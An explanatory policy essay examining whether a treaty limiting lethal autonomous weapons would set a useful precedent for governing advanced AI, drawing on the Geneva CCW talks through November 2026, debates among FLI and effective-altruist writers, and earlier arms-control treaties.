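# Whether a Treaty on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Would Help or Hurt the Governance of Advanced AI

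## The treaty under discussion and the two opposing claims

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks human targets without further human intervention. Since 2014, governments have discussed at the United Nations in Geneva whether to ban or restrict such weapons by treaty. The outcome also matters to people who work on the risks of advanced AI, meaning the most capable current and future general AI systems, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Some of these people want the weapons treaty partly because they expect it to make later agreements on AGI easier to reach. Others expect the campaign for it to use up trust, goodwill and attention that those agreements will need.

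### Which weapons count

The Kargu-2, a Turkish drone the size of a dinner plate, meets the definition if it works as its maker first advertised. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology) that it flies at 90 miles per hour and carries three pounds of explosive. He told a House of Lords inquiry that the maker originally advertised autonomous hits on human targets using face recognition (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Turkey's ambassador in Geneva has denied that the drone was ever autonomous. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a person picks each target. A missile defence system also falls outside it because it targets missiles, even though it may fire without human approval. The definition therefore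 depends on what a machine decides and whom it attacks, so it can cover one drone and exclude another that looks identical.

Governments have not settled on one wording. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN body that has discussed these weapons since 2017, adopted a description by consensus. It covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by an operator. This is wider than the definition above because it includes a weapon that hunts tanks and kills their crews. Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it may be wider still, because the word "capable", read literally, could include sensors and analysis software that might feed information to a weapon. It is unclear whether the experts intended this. On that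 reading, a commercial AI model that sorts images for a targeting network could count as part of a weapon.

Britain, by contrast, reserves "autonomous" for machines that can understand a commander's higher-level intent and calls nearly everything else "automated". Russell complained to the Lords that a government can renounce autonomous weapons under this definition without giving up any existing weapon.

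### What the treaty would do

The treaty design with the widest support is the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, so the usual phrase "a ban on killer robots" misdescribes it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, backs this approach. In an advocacy paper for governments, the ICRC (2026) said the aim was to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not all of them.

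The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft from December 2025, would prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, cannot be used lawfully for some other reason, or have effects that the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Armies could use all other autonomous weapons under conditions. Much of what these prohibitions cover is already law. As Russell reminded the Lords, a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is already illegal.

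Supporters of a stronger treaty want two additions. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose functioning nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) also asked for a ban on systems that target people directly. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots makes the second demand too, and complains in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that the experts have not addressed it. The difference matters for AGI because either ban would be a new rule about what people may delegate to AI, while a treaty like the December draft would mostly require armies to keep following existing rules when they use new machines.

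Treaty supporters want to keep "meaningful human control" in every use of force, but the content of this standard of human judgment remains in dispute. Taylor Jones acknowledges the dispute in a paper for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns for both a ban on autonomous weapons and limits on advanced AI. The paper, *FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (2020), lists "sufficient control" and "human in the loop" among the competing phrases. The practical disagreement is over whether a person must approve each attack or may set the kind of target, the area and the time, and leave the rest to the machine.

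The December draft took the looser course. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and it listed measures to that end:

- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself;
- a bar on the system significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning in the field.

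Some governments would not accept even this. In the Xinhua dispatch *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, Tan (2026) relays a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards deleted on the last day of the September session, including human review of AI-selected military targets before a strike.

The draft did not provide for international inspectors. Each state would review the legality of its own weapons, exchange practices with other states if it chose to, and investigate its own incidents.

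### The forum and its veto

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that has 128 parties according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The convention is a framework, and its five protocols set the rules on particular weapons, including a ban on blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly sought a sixth protocol.

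By custom, the parties to the CCW act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision by objecting. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules in August 2026, some of them outside the CCW, but under the consensus rule such a majority cannot open negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, at the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, Russia refused the word "negotiate" and the parties settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument of uncertain legal force. Drafters also weaken texts in advance to avoid a veto, which makes its effect harder to see.

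States that want to go faster have other routes. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree, a negotiating conference open to every state must follow. Governments could also negotiate a separate treaty outside the CCW. That treaty would probably have a stronger text but include fewer of the major military powers. Their absence would be a serious drawback for anyone who cares about the treaty mainly for its effect on AGI governance, since the United States is a leading opponent of binding rules and home to several leading AI companies.

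### What governing advanced AI would ask of states

An agreement on advanced AI would require governments to limit which systems anyone may build or deploy. Private companies build most of those systems, so a government would have to bind firms on its own territory and then convince its rivals that it had done so. Governments get little practice at binding firms in the Geneva talks because, as far as Russell knows, the CCW does not let corporations take part. Compliance would also have to be checked differently. Russell conceded to the Lords that trying to contain targeting software is probably futile, and proposed that a weapons ban apply to hardware instead. Large factories are hard to hide. A treaty could require a physical gap between a piloted drone's computer and its firing circuits, and inspectors could compare the number of drones with the number of piloting stations. With an AI model,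 inspectors would have no comparable object to count. The closest they could come is finding the chips and data centres on which a company trains and runs the model, and they would still need to learn what it can do.

### How a treaty might help, and how the campaign might hurt

FLI holds that the two problems are linked. Jones called the governance of autonomous weapons an early test of whether the world can coordinate on trustworthy AI. The central claim of this view, which can be called the precedent claim, is that agreeing limits on autonomous weapons would make agreement on advanced AI more likely. The claim combines several mechanisms, and one could operate without the others.

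The most direct benefit is a legal and moral precedent for human control. If states wrote into law that a person must decide on the use of lethal force, later negotiators could extend the principle to other decisions that people hand to machines. Later agreements that borrowed the treaty's wording or reasoning would be evidence of this effect. Officials from rival powers would also gain practice in bargaining over fast-changing software under mutual suspicion, and some of that skill might survive even if the talks failed. If it did, the same people, drafts or methods would turn up in talks on advanced AI. Finally, a treaty might create institutions that a later agreement could reuse, such as a technical secretariat, common testing standards or a procedure for reporting incidents. This last benefit depends most on the treaty's text, because a treaty that left every check to national governments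 would create little for a later agreement to reuse.

The opposing view has supporters in parts of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. These supporters worry more about the campaign for the treaty than about the treaty itself, and their view also consists of several claims.

One possible loss is credibility with the defence ministries, armed forces and contractors whose expertise and consent an AGI agreement would probably need. If they come to regard people who warn about AI as ill-informed on military matters, or as hostile to the military, they may discount the next warning. Another is goodwill, because an official can think a campaigner competent and still resent the pressure. Russell encountered some of this resentment after addressing the CCW in 2015. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela were delighted,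 but the Americans and British were not. Russell suspected that they wanted to preserve their military superiority. The episode is evidence of annoyance, but it doesn't show whether the annoyance lasted or spread to other AI questions.

Campaigners, donors, diplomats and journalists who focus on drones also have less attention for AGI, unless drones first got them interested in AI. The effect could therefore be positive or negative, and data is needed to determine which.

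If the talks publicly stall, governments may also conclude that limits on military AI are impossible to achieve, or that they can block them without consequence. FLI's own argument gives this worry some force, since Jones wrote that if states cannot avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons, it is "nearly impossible" to see how they avoid a reckless race to AGI. A weak agreement may carry a similar risk. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* describes a split among policymakers. Some fear that overly modest measures will rule out stronger ones, while others see even non-binding results as steps in building a norm.

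Several of the best-known participants in the weapons debate argue on grounds other than the precedent claim, though their positions affect whether a treaty comes about. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want a treaty to protect civilians and uphold the laws of war. Russell warns that humanity could lose control of AI, but he supports a ban mainly because cheap autonomous drones could become weapons of mass destruction. According to Russell, the American and Russian governments consider a ban unnecessary.

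### What the evidence can show

No treaty on lethal autonomous weapons exists, so nobody can measure how one affects AI governance. The campaign for one has run for more than a decade, and any damage it does to credibility or goodwill should have left some trace by now. Those who expect a treaty to help are therefore predicting the effects of something that has not happened, while the sceptics are mostly describing harms that researchers could in principle look for today. Both could be right, if a treaty would help but a long, unsuccessful campaign for one does harm.

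Reasoning can show whether the proposed links make sense, for instance whether a rule about choosing human targets has any bearing on a company training a model, but not how strong those links are. Earlier arms treaties can show whether one agreement tended to lead to another, but there are few of them, and improved relations between rivals can produce two treaties in a row even if the first did not cause the second.

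The record of the Geneva talks is the most direct evidence, because it shows how particular governments behave when asked to accept limits on military AI. But it is a single case, in a forum with an unusually strict decision rule, and a failure there may reflect the rule more than the topic. The evidence on credibility and attention comes from cases, surveys and experiments. An experiment can isolate the effect of one message on one audience, which diplomatic history cannot, but a finding about ordinary voters may not hold for a defence ministry. A documented dispute between a government and an AI developer, such as the Pentagon's with Anthropic, involves the right kind of people but has too many causes to isolate the effect of any one.

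## Arguments and earlier treaties: would a weapons ban carry over to AGI?

In a 2020 essay for effective altruists, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in detail that a treaty on autonomous weapons would set a precedent for governing advanced AI. He had the impression that many effective altruists thought autonomous weapons were unimportant, but he had never seen anyone argue this in writing. Several readers replied with arguments for that view.

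### Aguirre's case for an early win

Aguirre starts from the similarities between autonomous weapons and AGI. Both give rivals a reason to race. Governments and armed forces are bound to be involved in the weapons and may well be involved in AGI. In both cases, secrecy is likely, and people may lose the ability to predict or control what they have built. The danger also shifts over time from systems that work badly to systems that work well.

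Aguirre argues that a country in an AGI race loses if it fails to compete, but also if the competition leaves everyone less safe. Escaping this requires an agreement between rivals, and he doubts that the methods and institutions for one would appear quickly once AGI made them necessary. Civilian bodies that work on AI, such as the OECD, leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the conflicts over national power that would dominate the worst kind of AGI race.

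Aguirre thought autonomous weapons were the easiest issue for military powers to agree on, because most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them, and no strong industry lobby was yet pushing for them. He argued that a treaty would show rivals they can do better by coordinating than by racing, set a first agreed limit on which decisions people may hand to machines, and give negotiators experience they could use again. He also hoped that armies which learned how unpredictable these weapons are would become more careful with other powerful AI, though a few bad field trials could teach them that without a treaty.

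Aguirre's argument does not imply the converse claim, which Jones made for FLI, that failure on the weapons would leave little hope of avoiding a race toward AGI. States might refuse to give up a useful drone and still agree to hold back a system they feared nobody could control. The converse holds only if the weapons talks fail for a reason that would also apply to AGI, such as rivals being unable to trust any agreement about software. Jones also linked the two problems morally, arguing that if governments accept that an algorithm may decide to kill someone, they will find it harder to insist on human responsibility when algorithms are used in courts or hospitals.

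Emilia Javorsky, who led the Future of Life Institute's advocacy on the weapons, went further in the institute's 2021 podcast episode *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms*. Without an agreement that AI should not kill people on the basis of sensor data, she said, "we are completely toast" in the pursuit of a good future with AI. As evidence, she compared biotechnology with nuclear power. Biotechnology is celebrated for its cures and vaccines, arguably because governments stigmatised biological weapons early, while the legacy of nuclear weapons held back peaceful nuclear power for decades. Reactor accidents probably explain much of that delay. The comparison also concerns public trust in an industry, which might give AI companies a reason to want a weapons ban, but a trusted industry isn't necessarily easier to restrain.

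### Russell's weaker claim

Russell, the campaign's best-known scientist, has claimed much less. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he argued from national self-interest "rather than appealing to higher principles" and did not claim that a ban would help with AGI.

Lucas Perry, who hosted the Future of Life Institute podcast, asked Russell whether the weapons offered a precedent for governing AI. Russell spent most of his answer on why nations should not race for AGI. He said AGI would be a source of practically unlimited wealth, and that a country trying to keep it to itself would be like someone trying to control every copy of a digital newspaper. He then said that countries could start by agreeing not to get into an arms race over physical weapons, and "I think that would help." He did not say how much it would help, or that later efforts would fail without it, so his answer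 supports the modest version of the precedent claim but not Javorsky's.

### The replies to Aguirre

Ben Pace, who helps run an online forum on AI risk, doubted that a treaty about war was the right tool. He thought it at least 30% likely that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from efforts to do science and engineering or to sell profitable services. Aguirre largely conceded the point. He wrote that if AGI develops mainly in the private sector, work on weapons becomes less relevant as a precedent and bodies like the OECD matter more, but that people should prepare for several scenarios. This concession matters more now because private companies build the most capable systems. Aguirre's argument would be somewhat stronger if governments took control of those companies or started directing their work.

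Pace also feared that the treaty would achieve little and use up the goodwill available for global rules on AI. Aguirre saw no reason to think that goodwill is in fixed supply. He thought one agreement usually provides precedents and mechanisms for the next, although he allowed that goodwill might work more like political capital, which a party can spend only once. Pace then explained that he meant goodwill between regulators and the people they regulate. He thought AI companies that had been subject to a pointless and costly rule on military machine learning would expect later rules to be similar and resist them. The two men were partly discussing different groups, and diplomats could become more willing to negotiate even as companies became less willing to comply. Pace's worry also depends on how much the rule costs AI developers. A treaty like the December 2025 draft, which leaves states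 to review their own weapons, would probably cost them little.

Pace doubted that requiring a "human in the loop" would achieve much, because an army could comply by having someone in an office press "confirm" all day without understanding the machine's reasoning. He wanted campaigners to have a workable proposal before they began. Aguirre answered that experts FLI had brought together had come up with plenty of good ideas.

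Oliver Habryka, who runs the same forum, was more worried about the campaigners' reputation. He thought it quite possible that every available rule on autonomous weapons would be bad, because a law has to be simple and also withstand people looking for loopholes. FLI works on both weapons and AGI, and he argued that if it won a bad rule on weapons, policymakers would have less reason to trust it on AGI. He therefore saw treating weapons as a test case as a reason for more caution.

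Aguirre replied that armies will have some policy on autonomous weapons whatever FLI does, and he thought they were unlikely to choose a better one without outside experts. He also rejected the comparison with domestic regulation, from which Habryka had drawn most of his examples. He said the right comparison was with arms agreements such as those on biological weapons and outer space, which he thought had large benefits and small drawbacks.

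One critic of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had interviewed lawyers about it and reported that they found it hopelessly ambiguous and didn't expect it to hold. A defender of the treaty blamed later governments for failing to update it. The critic answered that this failure was predictable, since repealing a rule is much harder than passing one. A weapons treaty might create a similar problem for AGI by fixing definitions of autonomy or control that later negotiators would have to work around. The experts' 2026 description of the weapons already shows how this could happen, because it is unclear how far it covers analysis software.

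A third critic, the pseudonymous kbog, argued that the aim with AGI should be safe and responsible development, and that a ban on autonomous weapons would give up a chance to practise it. Aguirre replied that hardly anyone wants to ban every autonomous weapon, so engineers could still practise on defensive and non-lethal systems. He thought the skill worth practising was agreement between potential enemies about which decisions to delegate. The two-tier approach answers much of kbog's objection, since it would regulate most autonomous weapons instead of banning them. There is still a disagreement about whether states should build AGI at all. A precedent for prohibition is valuable to people who want states to stop, but those who want AGI built safely would learn more from shared testing standards.

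kbog also suggested that states could reach agreement more easily on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity. Aguirre answered that few people care about such agreements, and that the point was to show that states can agree on something that matters to armed forces. This sits awkwardly with his claim that the weapons offer an easy win. The more armies value them, the more a treaty would prove and the less likely it becomes. kbog predicted that the weapons would stop looking like an easy case as they became more useful in battle. According to Transformer, autonomous weapons now cause casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

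### Giving up weapons that have a substitute

Robert Trager, a political scientist, argued in a letter printed in Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* that major powers do not normally give up militarily important technologies for which they have no substitute.

Biological weapons fit the rule well. The powers that renounced them had nuclear weapons, which they considered more effective for the same purpose. They could accept a treaty without inspections because a country that cheated would gain only a limited advantage. When the Soviet Union did cheat on a large scale, the security of the other parties did not suffer much. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022), Trager adds that the later treaty on chemical weapons does include monitoring because armies thought those weapons more useful on the battlefield.

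Autonomous weapons fit it badly. Trager expects them to combine precise targeting with safety for their operators, and eventually to do things no other weapon can. A remotely piloted drone is only a partial substitute. Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone swarms, pointed out on the Future of Life Institute podcast that an enemy can jam the signal to a piloted drone, while an autonomous one can carry on without it. Trager concluded that the major powers would not give these weapons up, and that neither would smaller ones if they feared their rivals had them.

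Small anti-personnel drones may be an exception. Large armies have other ways to kill soldiers, and they would gain security if terrorists and minor powers could not buy swarms. Aguirre named such drones as the first candidates for prohibition, largely for this reason. Russell described a compromise that would set a minimum size and explosive payload, which would let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. He took the idea from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. But he conceded in Issues in Science and Technology that, under such a deal, the principle that machines can decide whom to kill would in practice become widely accepted. This is a serious problem for the precedent claim, because the ban that the major powers are most likely to accept would weaken the principle that FLI wants to carry over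 to AGI.

AGI looks like an even harder case under Trager's rule, although he does not apply it to AGI. A system that can do most intellectual work could replace many other technologies and would have no substitute. Undetected cheating might also give one side a decisive advantage, so every party would want intrusive inspections. States have refused such inspections before, as when the Soviet Union rejected strict monitoring under the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control.

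There are two possible ways around this. Specialised AI systems, such as ones that design drugs or find software flaws, might provide enough of AGI's benefits to substitute for it. Or governments might conclude that AGI would endanger its owner as much as anyone else. Trager similarly argues that rivals might agree not to develop technologies that undermine nuclear deterrence, because everyone would be worse off with them. In either case, a weapons treaty might give governments better tools for an agreement but would do little to make them want one, because that motive would come from what they believe about AGI.

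For autonomous weapons, Trager prefers non-proliferation to a ban. A few states would be allowed to keep the advanced versions, would have an incentive to stop their spread, and would offer security guarantees to states that went without. He points out that the nuclear regime works this way. Applied to AGI, this approach would allow a small group of licensed builders. That might appeal to someone who fears terrorists getting AGI, but it offers much less to someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to build it safely.

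### What earlier treaties led to

The treaties that campaigners cite most often differ in ways that matter for the comparison with AGI.

| Treaty | United States, Russia and China | Checks on compliance | Later agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All joined | No inspections; states consult each other about suspicions | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) |
| Protocol on blinding lasers (1995) | All joined | No inspections | None so far; a reason for holding the autonomous weapons talks in the CCW |
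| Landmine treaty (1997) | None joined | States report on themselves; campaigners monitor | Cluster munitions treaty (2008) |

The Future of Life Institute and its allies prefer the biological weapons treaty as a model, but they disagree about how well it worked. Jones considers it a net benefit even without an enforcement mechanism. Russell told the institute's podcast that, because nobody verified compliance, the Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing. He therefore accepts what he takes to be the American position, that an unverified treaty may not serve American interests if others cheat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the Soviet programme stayed secret until defectors exposed it.

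Trager nonetheless thinks the ban greatly reduced the influence of these weapons, since Syria was the only state that had recently claimed to have any and scientists could not admit to working on them. Similar stigma might discourage researchers from joining an illegal AGI project, but it would be poor protection if a single hidden project could cause a disaster.

The blinding laser protocol is closer to what an AGI agreement would have to do, because governments banned the weapon before armies had fully developed it. Kallenborn observed on the same podcast that states have usually outlawed weapons only after widespread use, and he thought that fear would be needed to get a ban on autonomous weapons sooner. But Communications of the ACM points out that blinding lasers, like landmines, were fairly simple to define, and that investigators can prove their use afterwards. Autonomy is harder to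 regulate because an army can add it to almost any weapon and then hide it. AGI developers could hide a dangerous capability in a similar way, so a workable method for detecting autonomy in software would be useful to later negotiators. Russell's proposal would control hardware instead, so they would learn less from it about detecting hidden capabilities.

The landmine treaty shows that a group of willing states can produce a strong ban without the major powers. Bode et al. (2023) see a similar route outside the CCW as the way forward on autonomous weapons, if some group is ready to lead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) doubts that it would work as well. Mines had harmed civilians in conflicts worldwide, so a ban did some good even without the United States, Russia and China, whereas only the most advanced militaries were likely to use autonomous weapons for some time. The spread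 of cheap drones has weakened this argument as it applies to weapons, but it remains strong for AGI, because very few countries could build the most capable systems and an agreement without them would restrain almost nobody. Even the landmine ban has proved fragile, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving it.

Earlier treaties did sometimes make later ones easier to reach. The clearest example is the series of bans on chemical and biological weapons. The Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited poison gas, but armies used it anyway in the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the possession of biological ones. Article IX of the 1972 treaty also committed its parties to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Those negotiations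 took another 21 years. By then Iraq had used gas on a large scale and the Cold War had ended, so the commitment was hardly the only reason they succeeded. But it kept the subject on the agenda and gave negotiators a text to build on.

Political scientists call part of this process grafting, in which campaigners attach a new prohibition to one that people already accept. Supporters of the cluster munitions treaty, for example, borrowed both the moral argument and the negotiating method of the landmine campaign. An existing treaty can also provide a forum for new talks. The UN's then disarmament chief recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that the CCW seemed "a perfect fit" for autonomous weapons, partly because it already contained the laser protocol. Holding the talks there also meant accepting the CCW's consensus rule.

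The Kennedy administration regarded a partial nuclear test ban as necessary, though not sufficient, for keeping the number of nuclear states small. The test ban came in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. According to Trager, the administration also promised to keep nuclear weapons out of German hands, which was central to the wider bargain with Moscow. The test ban helped limit proliferation partly because a country that cannot test finds it harder to build a reliable bomb. A ban on autonomous weapons would have no comparable effect on AGI, since a company can train a general model without building weapons.

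Some restrictions have failed. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a paper for the US Army War College, includes unrestricted submarine warfare among its precedents for autonomous weapons. In the 1930s the naval powers agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships before the crews were safe, but they abandoned the rule during the Second World War. Submarines that surfaced to give warning were easy to destroy, so the rule took away most of their value. This is the outcome one would expect from Trager's argument.

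In all the successful examples, the earlier treaty covered a similar weapon or limited a step toward the same weapon. None carried a rule from a battlefield weapon to a general-purpose civilian technology, as the precedent claim requires. A later AI agreement might also borrow from a treaty closer to the particular danger, in which case it would not need a treaty on autonomous weapons. For example, CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, suggests supplementing the Biological Weapons Convention to deal with AI that helps people design pathogens.

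### Ruhl's alternative

In *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (2022), written for the donor-advice organisation Founders Pledge, Christian Ruhl accepts that military AI could affect the risks from AGI but argues that donors should focus on something other than a legally binding ban. He says that the largest organisations already concentrate on humanitarian harm and that a ban is not the most achievable remedy.

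The report's summary, Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, focuses on strategic risks, those that make war between great powers or the use of nuclear weapons more likely. Machines may speed up decisions until commanders have no time to think. Officers may trust a computer's recommendation too readily, and complicated systems may fail in ways that an enemy mistakes for an attack. Military competition could also encourage states to neglect safety in more advanced AI. Ruhl wants donors to fund both research on these risks and work on confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to reduce the danger of accidents. He would start with the states most likely to build and use the systems, possibly in talks between just two of them.

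This approach gives up the legal line that Aguirre wanted, but it brings in the governments whose consent an AGI agreement would need and asks them for things they may want anyway. Trager gives the Cold War example of the United States, which developed locks that prevent the unauthorised arming of a nuclear weapon and shared the technology with the Soviet Union. Rivals could in principle also share methods for testing or controlling advanced AI, although a technique that makes a model more reliable may also make it more useful to an opponent.

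Aguirre thought that lesser measures were unlikely to reduce the dangers of autonomous weapons by much. Jones was more open to them. The options she listed for FLI included weapons reviews, political declarations and agreements outside the CCW, which she thought could build the political will for a later treaty. If she is right, donors do not have to choose permanently between Ruhl's programme and a ban. They would still have to decide which to fund first, and judge whether a public campaign for a ban would make officials less willing to join quieter talks.

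## The record of the Geneva talks and its effect on AI diplomacy

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for twelve years without adopting a binding rule. That result matters less to the precedent claim than which governments objected, what they objected to, and whether anyone working on advanced AI has borrowed from the talks.

### From 2014 to the three-year mandate

According to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting*, the first serious discussions took place at CCW meetings in 2014, when killer robots still seemed like science fiction. The Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017 and agreed on guiding principles in 2019. One principle, quoted in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), is that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot be transferred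 to machines. The principles are not binding, but the United States and Russia both accepted them.

Governments could not agree to turn the principles into rules. At the CCW's five-yearly review conference in December 2021, many countries wanted a ban. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) lists the United States, Russia, Britain, India and Israel among the opponents. In May 2023 the experts sent observers out of the room at Russia's insistence, then concluded that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot be used lawfully. *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, by the British campaign group Article 36, called this conclusion circular.

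That November the CCW's parties gave their expert group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", but left open whether the instrument would be binding. About halfway through that period, Varella (2024) wrote in *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* that the group could hardly be further from a meaningful result.

The 2025 sessions went better, but they exposed a disagreement over the legal status of human control. Most states accepted the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan held that the laws of war already require such control, while the United States held that it is useful guidance on how to obey the law but not a legal requirement in itself. On the American view, AGI negotiators would have no existing legal principle of human control to extend.

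Support for negotiations grew quickly outside the group of sceptics. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 parties ready to negotiate. In November, 156 states backed a resolution on the weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. By September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), 76 states supported negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, more than the majority needed to call a negotiating conference under Article 8 of the convention. But the convention requires states to adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the convention itself, by consensus, so a single state could probably still block the final text.

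### The expert report of September 2026

The experts' last session was due to end on 4 September but ran into the early hours of 5 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. The UN had switched off its cameras, and campaigners had been asked to leave. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly twice the number that many other countries sent.

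The report that all parties then adopted still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. On its face, this is more than the United States had accepted a year earlier, and it is the best evidence in the record that the talks can change a reluctant government's position.

The deletions went well beyond human review of targets chosen by AI. The final text omits earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to ethical considerations, and to the design and development of weapons. It also covers only the laws of war, while earlier drafts covered international law in general. AGI negotiators could most easily have reused these deleted parts. A rule on explainability could apply to any AI system, and an agreement on AGI would have to cover development, because a dangerous system might do harm before anyone deliberately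 deployed it. The laws of war barely cover a company training a model in peacetime.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due later that year. Their proposal would have built on the September text. Løvold (2026) notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that it named no specific prohibitions. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable ending in 2028.

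On 29 October, 163 countries voted in the General Assembly committee for the CCW to advance to negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against and nine countries abstained.

The Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Delegates worked informally all week to get around the veto. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen (2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*) that they never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Rauf thinks many delegations resent the EU for speaking strongly about Ukraine and saying little about Gaza, which would mean that some of the week's trouble was unrelated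 to AI.

The United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, relays a Politico report that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" in place of a binding protocol. Løvold followed the mandate through its successive drafts:

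| Date and time | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a treaty, with a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | "Negotiate" a "protocol", or perhaps "consider and formulate" an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Produce an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
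| Saturday 21 November, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By two in the morning the treaty's supporters had dropped any promise that the result would be binding, so Russia was refusing to negotiate even a text that might be voluntary. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the supporters made concessions because they feared leaving with nothing. A group of experts will work on the instrument and report in 2028.

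Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but said the glass could be seen as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, welcomed it as a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark, a founder of FLI, blamed the consensus principle for "an empty agreement" and said states had decided it was enough to talk about the weapons for a fourteenth year.

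Governments that want binding rules could take the subject to the General Assembly or start separate talks, as Norway did with the Oslo Process, which produced the cluster munitions treaty. No such process was under way when Deen reported on 24 November. Rauf expected the decision to depend on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028, so it could be two more years before anyone tries another route.

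### Why the talks stalled, and what follows for AGI

The simplest explanation is that military powers will not accept limits on AI they find useful. Events outside the CCW support this explanation. At a summit on military AI in Spain in early 2026, the United States and China declined to back even a non-binding statement, BTW Media reports, although no country there had a veto. The Dutch defence minister called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which states favour responsible AI in theory but fear falling behind enemies who ignore the rules.

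Yet American policy has changed. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in November 2025, which passed by 166 votes to 5. The change of president seems a likelier cause than AI's increased usefulness to armies. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports the American delegation's objection that the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. A government that holds this view would presumably object to an AGI treaty too, unless it came to fear AGI more than it dislikes international control. A later government might be easier to persuade.

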